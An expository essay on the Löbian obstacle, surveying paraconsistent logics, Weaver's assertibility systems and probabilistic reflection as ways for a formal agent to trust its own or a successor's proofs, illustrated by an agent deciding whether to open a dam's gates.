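Priest prefers to give up modus ponens rather than contraction, although contraction looks more dubious at first. He suspects that arithmetic without contraction would lose many standard results, whereas there are arithmetics in LP that prove every truth about the ordinary numbers. In the simplest kind, all the numbers from some point on, say 100, count as a single object. An equation is true if it holds for some of the numbers that the object replaces, and false if it fails for some. Then "100 = 101" is both true and false, "2 + 2 = 4" is true only and "0 = 1" is false only. By the collapsing lemma, every sentence that was true of the ordinary numbers is still at least true after the merger, meaning that it is true but may also be false. Because only 101 objects remain, a program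 can compute which sentences are at least true, so those sentences can be the theorems of an axiomatic theory.

Such a theory T proves the reflection principle, ¬□A ∨ A, for every sentence A. If T proves A, the principle follows from A. If T does not prove A, then ¬□A is a truth of arithmetic, so T proves ¬□A, and the principle follows from that. T also proves both the Gödel sentence G, which is equivalent to ¬□G, and its negation. If T did not prove G, G would be true, and T would therefore prove it. So T proves G. Then □G is true and G is false, so ¬G is true and T proves it too. Priest reports that nobody knows whether these theories prove Henkin's sentence, "this sentence is provable".

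This system affirms its own soundness without proving everything, but an agent that came to accept □Safe(b) could not use the soundness principle to conclude Safe(b). The principle uses LP's conditional, which does not support modus ponens. For an unprovable A, the principle holds only because T also proves ¬□A.

In his reply in Inference, Zach Weber agrees that Löb and Curry deserve the same treatment and that both proofs should fail, but he rejects Priest's way of blocking them. Priest's argument that arithmetic can do without modus ponens relies on the collapsing lemma, whose proof uses mathematical induction and modus ponens. If modus ponens is invalid, so is Priest's argument. Weber also doubts that "provable" keeps its ordinary meaning in these theories. From outside the theory, one can see that every arithmetical truth holds in it, but nothing inside it resembles the chains of deduction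 that mathematicians write.

Priest could rescue the lemma by answering that modus ponens is safe wherever there are no contradictions, and that the lemma's proof deals only with such cases. Weber's other complaint seems to me harder to answer, and it matters more for an agent, which has to reason within its own logic.

### Keeping every inference and giving up cut

The other approach uses the same tables with a different test of validity. *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence*, by Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, defines an argument as valid if its conclusion meets a weaker standard whenever its premises meet a stricter one. In the three-valued version, the conclusion must be at least true (t or b) whenever the premises are all true only (t). This logic is called ST, for "strict-to-tolerant", and its proponents apply it to vague words such as "tall" as well as to truth.

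Every classically valid argument passes this test. A counterexample would have premises with the value t and a conclusion with the value f. Changing each b among the simple sentences to t or f would preserve those values and give a counterexample in classical logic too. *Conservatively extending classical logic with transparent truth* (Ripley 2012) showed that all classical inferences remain valid when naive truth is added, including for sentences about truth. Modus ponens, conditional proof and contraction are all valid.

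The liar derivation then nearly reaches its conclusion. Let λ be the sentence ¬Tr(λ) itself, so that the truth rules apply to it directly.

1. Tr(λ) ⊢ Tr(λ). Identity.
2. Tr(λ), ¬Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. The rule for using a negation.
3. Tr(λ), Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. The rule for using a truth claim, since ¬Tr(λ) is λ.
4. Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. Contraction.
5. ⊢ ¬Tr(λ). Negation introduction.
6. ⊢ Tr(λ). The rule for proving a truth claim.

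None of these steps uses cut, and all are valid in ST. The liar has the value b, which suffices for a conclusion but not for a premise. ST therefore proves both the liar and its negation, while line 4 is valid only vacuously, because Tr(λ) never has the value t. Cut fails when applied to lines 6 and 4, where it would give ⊢ ⊥. Similarly, ST proves Curry's sentence κ, and the argument from κ to π is valid, but ST does not prove π.

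Ripley's defence of dropping cut, in *Paradoxes and Failures of Cut* (2013), starts from the idea that a sentence's meaning lies in the conditions for asserting and denying it. On this view, an argument is valid if it would be out of order to assert its premises and deny its conclusion. Line 6 then means that denying the liar is out of order, and line 4 means that asserting it is too. Cut would add that every sentence can be properly asserted or properly denied, and the liar is a plausible exception.

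Critics dispute how much of classical logic this preserves. Cut is a metainference, a rule that leads from valid arguments to another valid argument. In *The Logics of Strict-Tolerant Logic*, Rosenblatt, Barrio and Tajer (2014) argue that ST is weaker than classical logic once metainferences are considered, in a way similar to LP. ST and LP have the same theorems, and the case where A is b and B is f is a counterexample both to modus ponens in LP and to cut in ST. Zardini, in *The Final Cut*, objects that such a system proves things that seem repugnant in themselves, even if nothing more follows from them. "The liar is true and it is not" is presumably an example.

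Losing cut is a serious problem for mathematics, because mathematicians rely on cut whenever they use a lemma in a later proof. In pure classical logic, cut elimination shows that anything provable with cut is also provable without it, but this does not hold for arithmetic with induction. Dittrich (2021) points out in *A Nontransitive Theory of Truth over PA* that adding the rules of arithmetic to ST therefore yields less than ordinary arithmetic, and calls for a restricted form of cut that recovers all of arithmetic and still blocks the paradoxes. An agent would need something similar before it could store its results and use them in later proofs.

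### The halting problem as a paradox

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Weber and Cano-Jorge, in *A note on the logic of Turing's halting paradox* (2025), reconstruct the proof as a relative of the liar paradox. Suppose such a program existed, and that it returned 1 for "stops" and 0 for "runs forever". One could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own code. Contrary runs forever if the result is 1 and stops if it is 0. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop.

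Let B be "Contrary stops on its own code". Then B and ¬B follow from each other, and the rest is quick:

1. From B ⊢ ¬B, the negation rules and contraction give ⊢ ¬B.
2. From ¬B ⊢ B, they give ¬B ⊢ ⊥.
3. Cut joins the two and gives ⊢ ⊥.

Turing concluded that the supposed program does not exist. But the derivation has the liar's form, so someone who blames the logic for the liar could blame it here too. Dropping contraction, cut or the negation rules would block the derivation. Richard Sylvan and Jack Copeland argued in 2000 that what is computable depends on the logic. Ross Brady rejects excluded middle, which leaves him with "B if and only if not B" but no outright contradiction. Weber and Cano-Jorge show that rejecting excluded middle is not enough, because a version without negation derives 0 = 1 from the rules for "if", contraction and cut. Brady would also have to restrict conditional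 proof.

They doubt that any of this would make more things computable. If one accepts that Contrary both stops and does not, the halting program has to output both 1 and 0 for the same input, which apparently makes 0 equal to 1. If one accepts only Brady's "B if and only if not B", the program still loops forever, which is little improvement on Turing's result. They also report that Uwe Petersen, in an unpublished note, seems to have concluded that logic without contraction cannot carry out Turing's proof. That would show only that such a logic leaves the question open, since failing to prove that a program is impossible does not show how to write it.

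The halting argument also differs from the liar in a way that favours Turing's reading. People have a use for naive truth and some reason to keep it, whereas the halting program was only a supposition, and nobody loses anything by giving it up.

### A proposal for paraconsistent agents

Around 2015 a user of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a research site whose posts later moved to the Alignment Forum, posted *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, which applies LP to the Löbian obstacle. Its system, PA⋆, is a paraconsistent arithmetic that can prove its own T-schema. The agent performs an act a if it can prove a → G, where G is its goal. The central result, Theorem 2.4, is the reflection principle. As one commenter restated it, PA⋆ proves

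for every x, □φ(x) → φ(x).

The author derives from this that the agent's beliefs about its own general claims are coherent in the same way (Theorem 3.2). A parent could then trust a child that uses the same system, the child could trust its own child, and so on indefinitely.

When asked which step of Löb's proof fails in PA⋆, the author replied that some step must fail, since the theory has the T-schema and does not prove everything. The author guessed that either the law "if A and A → B, then B" fails or, more likely, sentences like Löb's L do not exist in the modal version of the logic. The second guess looks wrong for a system of arithmetic, where the diagonal lemma guarantees that L exists. Priest's analysis suggests that modus ponens or contraction fails instead, in which case whether the reflection principle is useful depends on the choice of conditional.

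With LP's own conditional, the parent can prove "if my child proves that b is safe, then b is safe", but cannot in general apply modus ponens to it. The author also suggested that the T-schema holds for the conditional of the related logic RM3, which does support modus ponens. In RM3, "if A then B" is only false when A is at least true and B is only false, and it is true when A is only false. A Curry sentence whose consequent is only false therefore has no value in RM3, and the T-schema cannot hold for it.

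Another commenter asked whether an act achieves G whenever the agent proves that it does, and whether there is at least some class of sentences for which PA⋆ proves only truths. The commenter compared PA⋆ with a system called BAD, which consists of first-order arithmetic plus the axiom that BAD is consistent. By Gödel's theorem BAD is inconsistent, so it proves everything, and an agent that relied on it would approve any successor and any act. PA⋆ is better than BAD in that there are sentences it does not prove, but this guarantees little, because it might still prove "opening all the gates is safe". In reply to other questions, the author said that almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent, but gave no class of sentences on which it is reliable.

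The same commenter raised the procrastination paradox, where the result again depends on the conditional. The argument for putting off pressing the button and the argument for approving a successor both infer "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C", where B is the claim that a suitable proof exists. This step is invalid in LP. When A is t, B is b and C is f, both premises are at least true, but "if A then C" is only false. An agent limited to LP's conditional therefore cannot use these arguments to justify waiting or to approve a successor, while an agent with a conditional that permits the step can do both.

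### Acting on "safe" and "not safe"

Suppose the agent at the dam proves both Safe(b) and ¬Safe(b). Its logic keeps the contradiction from spreading, so the agent doesn't go on to prove that every other act is safe. But it still has to open the gate or leave it shut. Under the draft's rule it opens the gate, because the rule requires a proof of Safe(b) and doesn't check for a proof of ¬Safe(b).

The draft suggested that the agent might notice the contradiction and respond to it. A commenter pointed out that nothing in the formal system does this, and proposed a stricter condition for acting, "a → G, and not a → ¬G", but suspected that "consistently" would be hard to express. The author thought the condition might work without bringing back the Löbian obstacle, because it merely requires a → G to have the value "true only", which is one of LP's values. The author also came to see the condition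 as necessary, because agents without it would take actions that they can prove will not achieve G.

The tables confirm the commenter's suspicion. Suppose the agent performs a, so that a is t, and suppose G is b. Then a → G and a → ¬G are both b. The negation of the latter is also b, and so is the whole condition. The act therefore passes the stricter rule in exactly the kind of case the rule was meant to exclude. Rewording the rule with "and", "or" and "not" doesn't help, because in LP a compound whose parts are all b is itself b.

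One could add an operator "just true" to the language, which gives the value t when applied to sentences that are true only and f when applied to all others. This creates a revenge paradox, a new paradox built from the notion meant to treat the old one. An example is the sentence "This sentence is not just true". If its value is t, it ought to be f, and if its value is b or f, it ought to be t. An agent's language with naive truth therefore cannot contain "just true", which the agent's safety rule needs.

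The agent could apply the test outside its logic, by also searching for a proof of ¬Safe(b) and refusing to act if it finds one. In a theory such as Priest's merged arithmetic, where a program can decide what is provable, the search would end. In general it need not, and an agent with a deadline might open the gate before it finds the second proof. Refusing also helps only if the agent has a safe alternative. If the theory proves that leaving the gate shut is both safe and unsafe, the agent has proofs both ways for each option and no reason in its logic to prefer either.

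## Replacing truth by assertibility

The remedies so far keep a truth predicate and change either its scope or the logic around it. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver proposes that an agent reason with assertibility instead. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In mathematics that justification is a proof, in the everyday sense of an argument that compels assent. It need not follow the rules of any particular formal system, so assertibility differs from provability in T as well as from truth. The agent at the dam would then open a gate once it had shown that "opening the gate is safe" is assertible.

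### The axioms, and the direction Weaver withholds

Write Asb(A) for "A is assertible". (Weaver writes a box, which here always means provability in a system.) The sentence A may itself contain Asb. There are six axioms:

1. Asb(A or B) ↔ Asb(A) or Asb(B).
2. Asb(A and B) ↔ Asb(A) and Asb(B).
3. If Asb(A(n)) for some number n, then Asb(for some n, A(n)).
4. Asb(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, Asb(A(n)).
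5. Asb(A → B) → (Asb(A) → Asb(B)).
6. A → Asb(A), for every formula A.

Axiom 6 is capture in its full strength, where provability has only D1. Release, Asb(A) → A, is missing.

Weaver argues constructively for capture, on the grounds that anything that counts as a proof must be recognisable as one, so a proof of A can readily be turned into a proof that A is provable. The logic is intuitionistic. Excluded middle applies to sentences of plain arithmetic but not to sentences that contain Asb, because proofs may refer to one another in a circle and leave it unsettled whether they are valid.

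Weaver withholds release, even though a compelling proof of A seems to show that A holds, because accepting it means vouching for all proofs at once, including those that use release. In *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) he grants that a compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but adds that "outrageous" doesn't entail "false". Mathematicians keep adopting new axioms, and nobody can guarantee that the growing collection will stay consistent. In some systems he does allow the weaker rule that someone who has actually proved Asb(A) may assert A.

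### "This sentence is not assertible"

Let L be equivalent to ¬Asb(L).

1. L ⊢ ¬Asb(L). By the construction of L.
2. L ⊢ Asb(L). By capture.
3. ⊢ ¬L. Lines 1 and 2 contradict each other.
4. ⊢ Asb(¬L). By capture.
5. ⊢ Asb(L) → Asb(⊥). From line 4 and axiom 5, since ¬L is L → ⊥.
6. ⊢ ¬¬Asb(L). From line 3 and the construction of L.

The derivation ends there without a contradiction. Release would produce one. It gives Asb(L) → L, and with line 3 that yields ¬Asb(L), which is L, contradicting line 3. Excluded middle would yield Asb(⊥). If L is assertible, Asb(⊥) follows by line 5. If it isn't, L holds, which contradicts line 3, and Asb(⊥) follows from the contradiction. Weaver's later papers call sentences like Asb(L) anomalous, meaning that the logic refutes their negation and that absurdity is assertible if they hold.

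A drawback of using assertibility is that a consistent agent can never prove that a dangerous act fails the test. Lines 5 and 6 together give ¬¬Asb(⊥), which Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, interprets as being unable to rule out that absurdity is assertible. Since everything follows from absurdity, the same steps give ¬¬Asb(A) for every sentence A, including "it is safe to open all the gates at the height of the storm". The agent therefore has to refuse dangerous acts because it has no proof that they pass.

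### A system that affirms the assertibility of its theorems

Take a system S that includes first-order arithmetic and add Asb, its six axioms, and induction for the larger language. Then add what Weaver calls the jump axiom, that every axiom listed so far is assertible. Capture already gives this for each axiom separately, but there are infinitely many of them, and the jump axiom covers them all in one sentence. Call the result S⁺, and let □ now mean provability in S⁺. Theorem 3.1 is that S⁺ proves

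for every sentence A, □A → Asb(A).

The proof goes through an arbitrary derivation in S⁺ line by line. The axioms are assertible by the jump axiom, and the jump axiom is assertible by capture. Modus ponens preserves assertibility by axiom 5 (with axiom 4 for general statements), so the last line is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof, because it concerns □A → A, and S⁺ never removes the Asb.

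S⁺ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For any number g, if g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, S⁺ can prove this by calculation. If g does code such a proof, S⁺ is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g codes no such proof. Either way, "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable and hence assertible. Axiom 4 then combines these claims into the single assertible claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which means that S⁺ is consistent.

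The value of this depends on which sentences are not assertible, and the axioms alone rule out none. Weaver points out that any model of S becomes a model of S⁺ if every sentence counts as assertible, so "Whatever I prove is assertible" could be true for a trivial reason. But if S is sound, Theorem 3.2 guarantees that for any false sentence of arithmetic A, S⁺ does not prove A, Asb(A), Asb(Asb(A)), or any longer sentence of this kind.

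The proof of Theorem 3.2 removes sentences in stages. It removes all false sentences of arithmetic at stage 0, and it always removes Asb(A) one stage after A. It removes a conditional A → B if at some stage B has been removed while A remains. Capture is never removed, because Asb(A) is never removed before A. Release for 0 = 1 is removed, because at stage 0 the proof removes 0 = 1 but not Asb(0 = 1). The proof never removes an axiom of S⁺, and modus ponens never yields a removed sentence from sentences that remain, so every theorem remains.

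Consistency of S would not be enough. Let S be first-order arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. S is consistent by Gödel's theorem, but S⁺ proves □(0 = 1). Asb(0 = 1) follows by Theorem 3.1, so an agent that acts on assertibility would approve every act.

### Four kinds of trust

Weaver changes the agent's rule of action accordingly. Under his "box rule", whenever a proof of A permits an act, a proof of Asb(A) permits it too. He tests the rule on four cases in which an agent seems entitled to act but ordinary provability doesn't permit the act.

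| Trust | What the agent has proved | How it gets to assertibility |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | □A, because an assistant using the same system reports a proof | Theorem 3.1 gives Asb(A) |
| Reflective | □A, because it has a method for producing a proof far too long to write out | Theorem 3.1 gives Asb(A) |
| Reflectively coherent | For every n, □A(n) | Theorem 3.1 gives Asb(A(n)) for every n, and axiom 4 gives Asb(for every n, A(n)) |
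| Disjunctive | A or □A | Theorem 3.1 gives "A or Asb(A)", and capture gives Asb(A) |

In the interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Weaver gives an example in which he wants to build a spaceship but must first be sure that it won't blow up. A program that he knows works reports that it has found a proof, but he still has to check the proof line by line.

A simpler rule could fix that much by letting □A permit whatever A permits. But suppose the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open conjecture about prime numbers) is true, and provably safe if it is false. Then he knows "A or □A" without knowing which, so the simpler rule doesn't help. It doesn't help with reflective coherence either. No consistent system that includes arithmetic can always pass from "for every n, □A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)", or it would prove its own consistency by the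 argument about g above.

The agent also cannot delete every "it is provable that" from its theorems. Arithmetic proves "if arithmetic proves its own consistency, it proves 0 = 1". Deleting the provability claims turns this into "if arithmetic is consistent, 0 = 1", which is false.

The disjunctive case relies on capture for A, which is a strong assumption once assertibility has a definite meaning. *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) defines assertibility relative to a given theory, a notion inspired by Weaver's. It satisfies his other axioms, but capture holds in general only for Σ sentences, roughly those that a search could confirm, which excludes "There will never be a flood."

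### Does assertibility lead to success?

The agent at the dam now concludes "it is assertible that opening the gate is safe", but it can't infer from this that opening the gate is safe. A designer who believes that S is sound can connect the two from outside, using Theorem 3.2. If the dam can be described in arithmetic, the designer knows that the agent will never prove an unsafe act assertibly safe. The agent cannot repeat this reasoning, just as it could not repeat the designer's argument about the suggester. This is perhaps tolerable for a single act, because the agent does the right thing and only its account of why is incomplete.

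Successors are harder, because the parent has to approve all their future acts together. Let G be the goal, and write Asbᵏ(G) for G with k copies of "it is assertible that" in front. Suppose the parent may act on a proof that its act leads to Asb⁹(G), and the child must prove that its own act leads to Asb⁸(G). Whatever act the child performs, it will have proved this conditional, which is therefore assertible by Theorem 3.1. By capture it is also assertible that the child performs the act, so Asb⁹(G) follows and the parent may build the child. All the agents use the same system, so the child can prove everything the parent can, unlike the children in the descending series. But k falls by one with each generation, and an agent that must prove that its act leads to G itself cannot approve any successor by this argument.

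For an infinite sequence of agents, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms making each constant one larger than the next, and requires the nth agent to prove a statement with κₙ copies of Asb. Any finite set of these axioms holds for suitable ordinary natural numbers, and a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so no contradiction arises. All of the axioms hold together only if κ₁ exceeds every ordinary natural number. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number and admits that the system is nonstandard.

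The procrastination paradox then returns. Let each agent either press the button or activate its successor, pressing by default. The first agent can prove that the second will do one or the other, and that whatever it does will have a proof of Asb(G) with κ₂ copies. That entitles the first agent to hand over. The second agent may hand over on the same grounds, and so may all the others, and no one presses the button. Theorem 3.2 offers no protection here. If G is false, Asbᵏ(G) goes at stage k, but there is no stage κ₁. In the finite line, by contrast, the last agent must press. (The polymorphic system of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also uses a κ, but theirs can be an ordinary number, and its agent presses.)

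Weaver expected any endless series of theories, each trusting the next, to need something nonstandard. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he credits a theorem of Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with making this precise. As Yudkowsky (2013) states their "Procrastination Theorem", if each theory in an endless series extending arithmetic proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Weaver also said in the interview that "something essential is missing" from the description of the problem. His 2013 paper suggests avoiding the problem by letting the successor prove theorems but not act. Delegation then reduces to naturalistic trust, but the agent cannot rewrite the parts of its code that control action.

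### The objection from an unknown number of steps

Weaver's ideas came up at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2013, and a post written there, *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, discusses a simpler rule of his that uses only provability. The agent may act if it proves that the act is safe, or that its safety is provable, or that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on to any depth. The post raises a doubt that Yudkowsky also had. Suppose the agent has an assistant that follows the same rule and shows it a lemma without saying how deep the proof went. The agent learns only that the lemma is provable at some depth, which it can't use, so it still doesn't trust a system that reasons exactly as it does.

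The objection also applies to assertibility. A parent whose child may use any depth learns only "it is assertible that, for some k, Asbᵏ(G)". The parent would need the converse of axiom 3 to extract a particular k, and Weaver does not include that converse.

The author's reply is a story about a mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor proved it. The advisor's proof was that her own advisor had proved it, and so on back through an infinite past. Each has checked that the previous one reasons soundly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem directly. Any acceptable form of trust has to exclude this, so something must decrease along the chain. In Weaver's rule, it is the displayed number. If one prover relies on another that shows 1584, it must show at least 1585, and within 1585 steps there is a prover that proved the theorem without relying on another. I find this persuasive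 as a defence of the finite count, but it is also an argument against the endless κ line, where the count never reaches zero.

The author expected Yudkowsky to answer that such chains occur only in infinitely large worlds. The post's response is that standard mathematics can describe those worlds, so a system that went wrong in them could turn the story into a proof of a contradiction. A commenter objected that even a tiny chance of error in the prover would undermine the argument. The reply was a concession that a real agent would need probabilities here, and that nobody yet understood well how to assign them to logical claims.

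### A truth predicate for meaningful sentences

Weaver returned to truth itself in October 2025. His system ATM has three predicates, Asb, Tr and Mng, for assertible, true and meaningful. The T-schema explains what it is for A to be true by appeal to what A means, so nobody is in a position to assert it for a sentence that may mean nothing. One can still assert that if A is meaningful, then its instance of the schema is assertible. Most of the axioms have this guarded form:

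- Mng(A), if A is grounded. Absurdity is grounded, and so is every sentence of the form Asb(A) or Mng(A). Compounds of grounded sentences are grounded, and Tr(A) is grounded if A is.
- A compound sentence is meaningful exactly when its parts are.
- Asb(A) → Mng(A).
- If A and B are assertible, so is "A and B". If A and A → B are assertible, so is B.
- Mng(A) → Asb(A → Asb(A)). This is capture.
- Mng(A) → Asb(Tr(A) ↔ A). This is the T-schema.
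- ¬Mng(A) → Asb(¬Tr(A)).
- If A is meaningful, any two names for it are interchangeable.

The laws of intuitionistic logic have the same guard. Besides conjunction and modus ponens, ATM has a rule for inferring A from a theorem Asb(A).

Now let λ be the liar, ¬Tr(λ), which is not grounded. If λ is meaningful, its T-schema is assertible, and so is absurdity. If λ is not meaningful, then ¬Tr(λ) is assertible. But ¬Tr(λ) is λ itself, and whatever is assertible is meaningful, so λ is meaningful after all, a contradiction. ATM therefore proves ¬¬Mng(λ) and Mng(λ) → Asb(⊥), so "the liar is meaningful" is anomalous, just as Asb(L) was. Weaver concludes that we cannot yet ask whether the liar is true. The definition of truth has one clause for meaningful sentences and another for meaningless ones, and nothing settles which clause applies to the liar.

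This differs from the familiar reply that the liar is meaningless. That reply invites a revenge paradox, since "This sentence is either meaningless or not true" would seem to be true if it were meaningless. ATM instead refutes the claim that the liar is meaningless. It is also consistent whichever sentences its names stand for, including variants such as "if this sentence is meaningful, it is not true."

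The consistency proof again removes sentences in stages, now arranged in infinitely many rounds, and it covers a very small language. ATM's sentences can describe only one another's assertibility, truth and meaningfulness. The language has no numbers, variables, "every" or "some", and self-reference comes from stipulated names instead of the diagonal lemma. For each of its theorems, ATM proves that the theorem is meaningful, assertible and true, but it can't state this for all of them at once. For the same reason, it can't state that "everything my successor proves is assertible". Weaver reports separate results for richer languages. In a 2015 book he proved that first-order arithmetic with assertibility alone is consistent and affirms its own soundness in the sense of Theorem 3.1. For reasoning that combines all three notions with "every" and "some", he cites consistency theorems in his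 book *Constructive Countablism* (2025).

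## Replacing proof by degrees of belief

Weaver's agent still needs a proof before it acts, even if the proof only shows that an act is assertibly safe. An agent could instead open the gate when it is 99.9 per cent sure that this is safe. Some of its doubt would be about the weather, which ordinary probability theory handles well. But a parent may have its successor's whole program and still not know what the program will do, because it hasn't had time to work it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory requires anything that follows from certain premises to be certain too.

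Probabilities also offer a way around the liar paradox. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain something close to its own probability function, even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate. The result came from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their paper, as quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), argues that little is lost by using probabilities, since in practice people already have to treat most meaningful assertions as more or less probable.

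### A sentence about its own probability

A function P assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence, including sentences that contain the symbol P. P is coherent if we can distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of a theory T (the complete ways things could be if T is true) so that P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A holds. Theorems of T then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and equivalent sentences have the same probability.

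Coherence doesn't yet connect the symbol P with the function P. A coherent function could give A probability 1 and also give probability 1 to "P(A) = 0". The reflection principle connects them:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b.

The first half is a fact about the function, and the second half is the probability the function assigns to a sentence describing that fact. The interval is open, so it excludes its endpoints a and b.

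Let Q be a sentence equivalent to P(Q) < ½. Exact self-knowledge would require P to assign probability 1 to whichever of "P(Q) < ½" and "P(Q) ≥ ½" is true.

- If P(Q) is below ½, then P gives probability 1 to "P(Q) < ½". That sentence is equivalent to Q, so P(Q) = 1.
- If P(Q) is at least ½, then P gives probability 1 to "P(Q) is at least ½". That is equivalent to "not Q", so P(Q) = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no coherent P has exact self-knowledge. The open-interval principle produces the same contradictions when P(Q) is below or above ½, but not when it is exactly ½. When P(Q) is ½, P gives probability 1 to "0.49 < P(Q) < 0.51" and to the same claim for every narrower open interval around ½. An agent with these beliefs knows P(Q) to any finite precision but does not know whether it is below ½, so Q can have probability ½ without contradiction.

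The liar also has the value ½ in Łukasiewicz's logic, but that value is a degree of truth. Q is false, since ½ is not below ½, and its probability of ½ measures only the agent's uncertainty.

### Why such a function exists

The proof looks for a function that describes itself correctly among all the functions that describe some function correctly. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the steps:

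1. Take the set of all coherent functions that give T probability 1. Any mixture of two of them is another (the set is convex), and the set is compact, which here means roughly that limits never lead out of it.
2. For each function P in the set, list every correct report of the form "a < P(A) < b".
3. Match P with all the functions that give probability 1 to every report on this list. There is always at least one, because one can take a model of T and let the symbol P stand for the function P.
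4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Brouwer's, then yields a function that is matched with itself. This function gives probability 1 to every correct report about itself, as the reflection principle requires.

Kakutani's theorem requires the matching in step 3 to still hold in the limit, which is why the intervals must be open. Suppose a sequence of functions approaches P, and P(A) lies strictly between a and b. Then from some point on, the functions in the sequence also give A a probability between a and b, so the reports about P are correct for those functions too. This can fail with closed intervals. For example, the numbers 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on approach ½, but only the limit is at least ½.

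### What the agent still cannot believe about itself

P obeys the reflection principle, but an agent with these beliefs cannot be certain that P does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that P(R) = 0, where R is the statement that P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle for every sentence. One can prove this with a sentence K equivalent to "P(K and R) < P(R)", which means roughly that K is less than certain given R.

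1. Suppose R and K both hold. By K, P(K and R) is less than P(R). By R, P gives probability 1 to that inequality, and so to K. But then P(K and R) equals P(R), a contradiction. So R and K cannot both hold.
2. It follows that P(K and R) = 0. If P(R) were above 0, the inequality would be correct, and by the reflection principle P would give it, and so K, probability 1. Then P(K and R) would equal P(R), which is above 0, another contradiction.

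The agent is therefore certain that its beliefs do not work the way they actually do. It also cannot come to trust itself by updating on evidence, because updating never raises a probability of 0. The post's author had hoped that P would give R a small positive probability, which would have left this possible.

A similar limit appears when the laws of probability are axioms of a classical theory. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) start from such a theory, with a rule that gives every theorem probability 1, and show that no consistent extension S of it proves the general claim "whatever S proves has probability 1". The axioms give 0 = 1 probability 0, so if S proved this claim, it could also prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in S, and hence that S is consistent. Weaver's system can prove the matching claim about assertibility only because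 it never proves that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

Cieśliński and colleagues also show that their theory becomes inconsistent with the axiom "if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1". The converse axiom does not cause inconsistency. They leave open whether a consistent extension can prove that the conditional probability of A, given that S proves A, is 1. That might be enough for a parent whose successor reports that a proof exists, since the parent could update on the report.

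An agent can also keep exact self-knowledge if it is stated differently. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, adapts Kripke's stages to probability, so that a sentence like Q has only a range of probabilities. Her version of self-knowledge begins "if it is *true* that the probability of A is at least a". This is consistent because the truth predicate leaves out the troublesome cases. An agent that needs a single number for Q would have to get it some other way. She also mentions Michael Caie's more radical suggestion that sentences like Q count against requiring rational beliefs to obey the laws of probability.

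### Endless series again

The probability that some number has a property ought to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Campbell-Moore reports that Christiano's construction badly violates this law. For some property, its probability function P gives probability 1 to "some number has it" and probability 0 to "at least one of the first n numbers has it", however large n is.

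Q already gives a milder example. If Q holds, P(Q) falls short of ½ by more than 1/n for some n. Since Q has probability ½, the claim that such an n exists has probability at least ½. But for each particular n, the reflection principle gives probability 1 to the claim that the shortfall is smaller than 1/n. This is close to the ω-inconsistency of the Friedman–Sheard theory, with probabilities in place of theorems.

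It also explains why the construction falls into the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent presses its button each day unless P gives probability 1 to its pressing the button later. Let Gₙ again be "the agent presses the button on day n or later", and suppose that P(G₁) is below 1. Then:

1. P(G₂) is also below 1, because G₂ implies G₁.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to "P(G₂) < 1", and so to the claim that the agent presses on day 1.
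3. So P(G₁) = 1 after all.

P(G₁) must therefore be 1, and the same argument applies to every later day. Each day the agent waits, certain that it will eventually press the button, and it never presses it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a closely related argument for reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. In that setting, it is also possible that no agent in an infinite sequence presses the button.

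P also has the practical drawback that it cannot be computed. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that no computable probability distribution can be coherent for first-order logic. A real agent would need probabilities that begin as rough estimates and improve as it thinks.

### Weighing proofs for and against

*Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* assigns probabilities to sentences by weighing the proofs for and against them. The method works over any theory, even an inconsistent one, so a contradiction in the theory no longer makes every act equally acceptable. In the simplest version, which the post takes from an earlier writer, a proof of length l bits has weight 2⁻ˡ, and the probability of a sentence is the weight of the proofs for it divided by the weight of all proofs for and against it. If the shortest proof that a gate is safe has 100 bits, the shortest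 proof that it is unsafe has 103 bits, and all other proofs are too long to matter, then the weights are in the ratio 8 to 1 and "the gate is safe" has probability 8/9.

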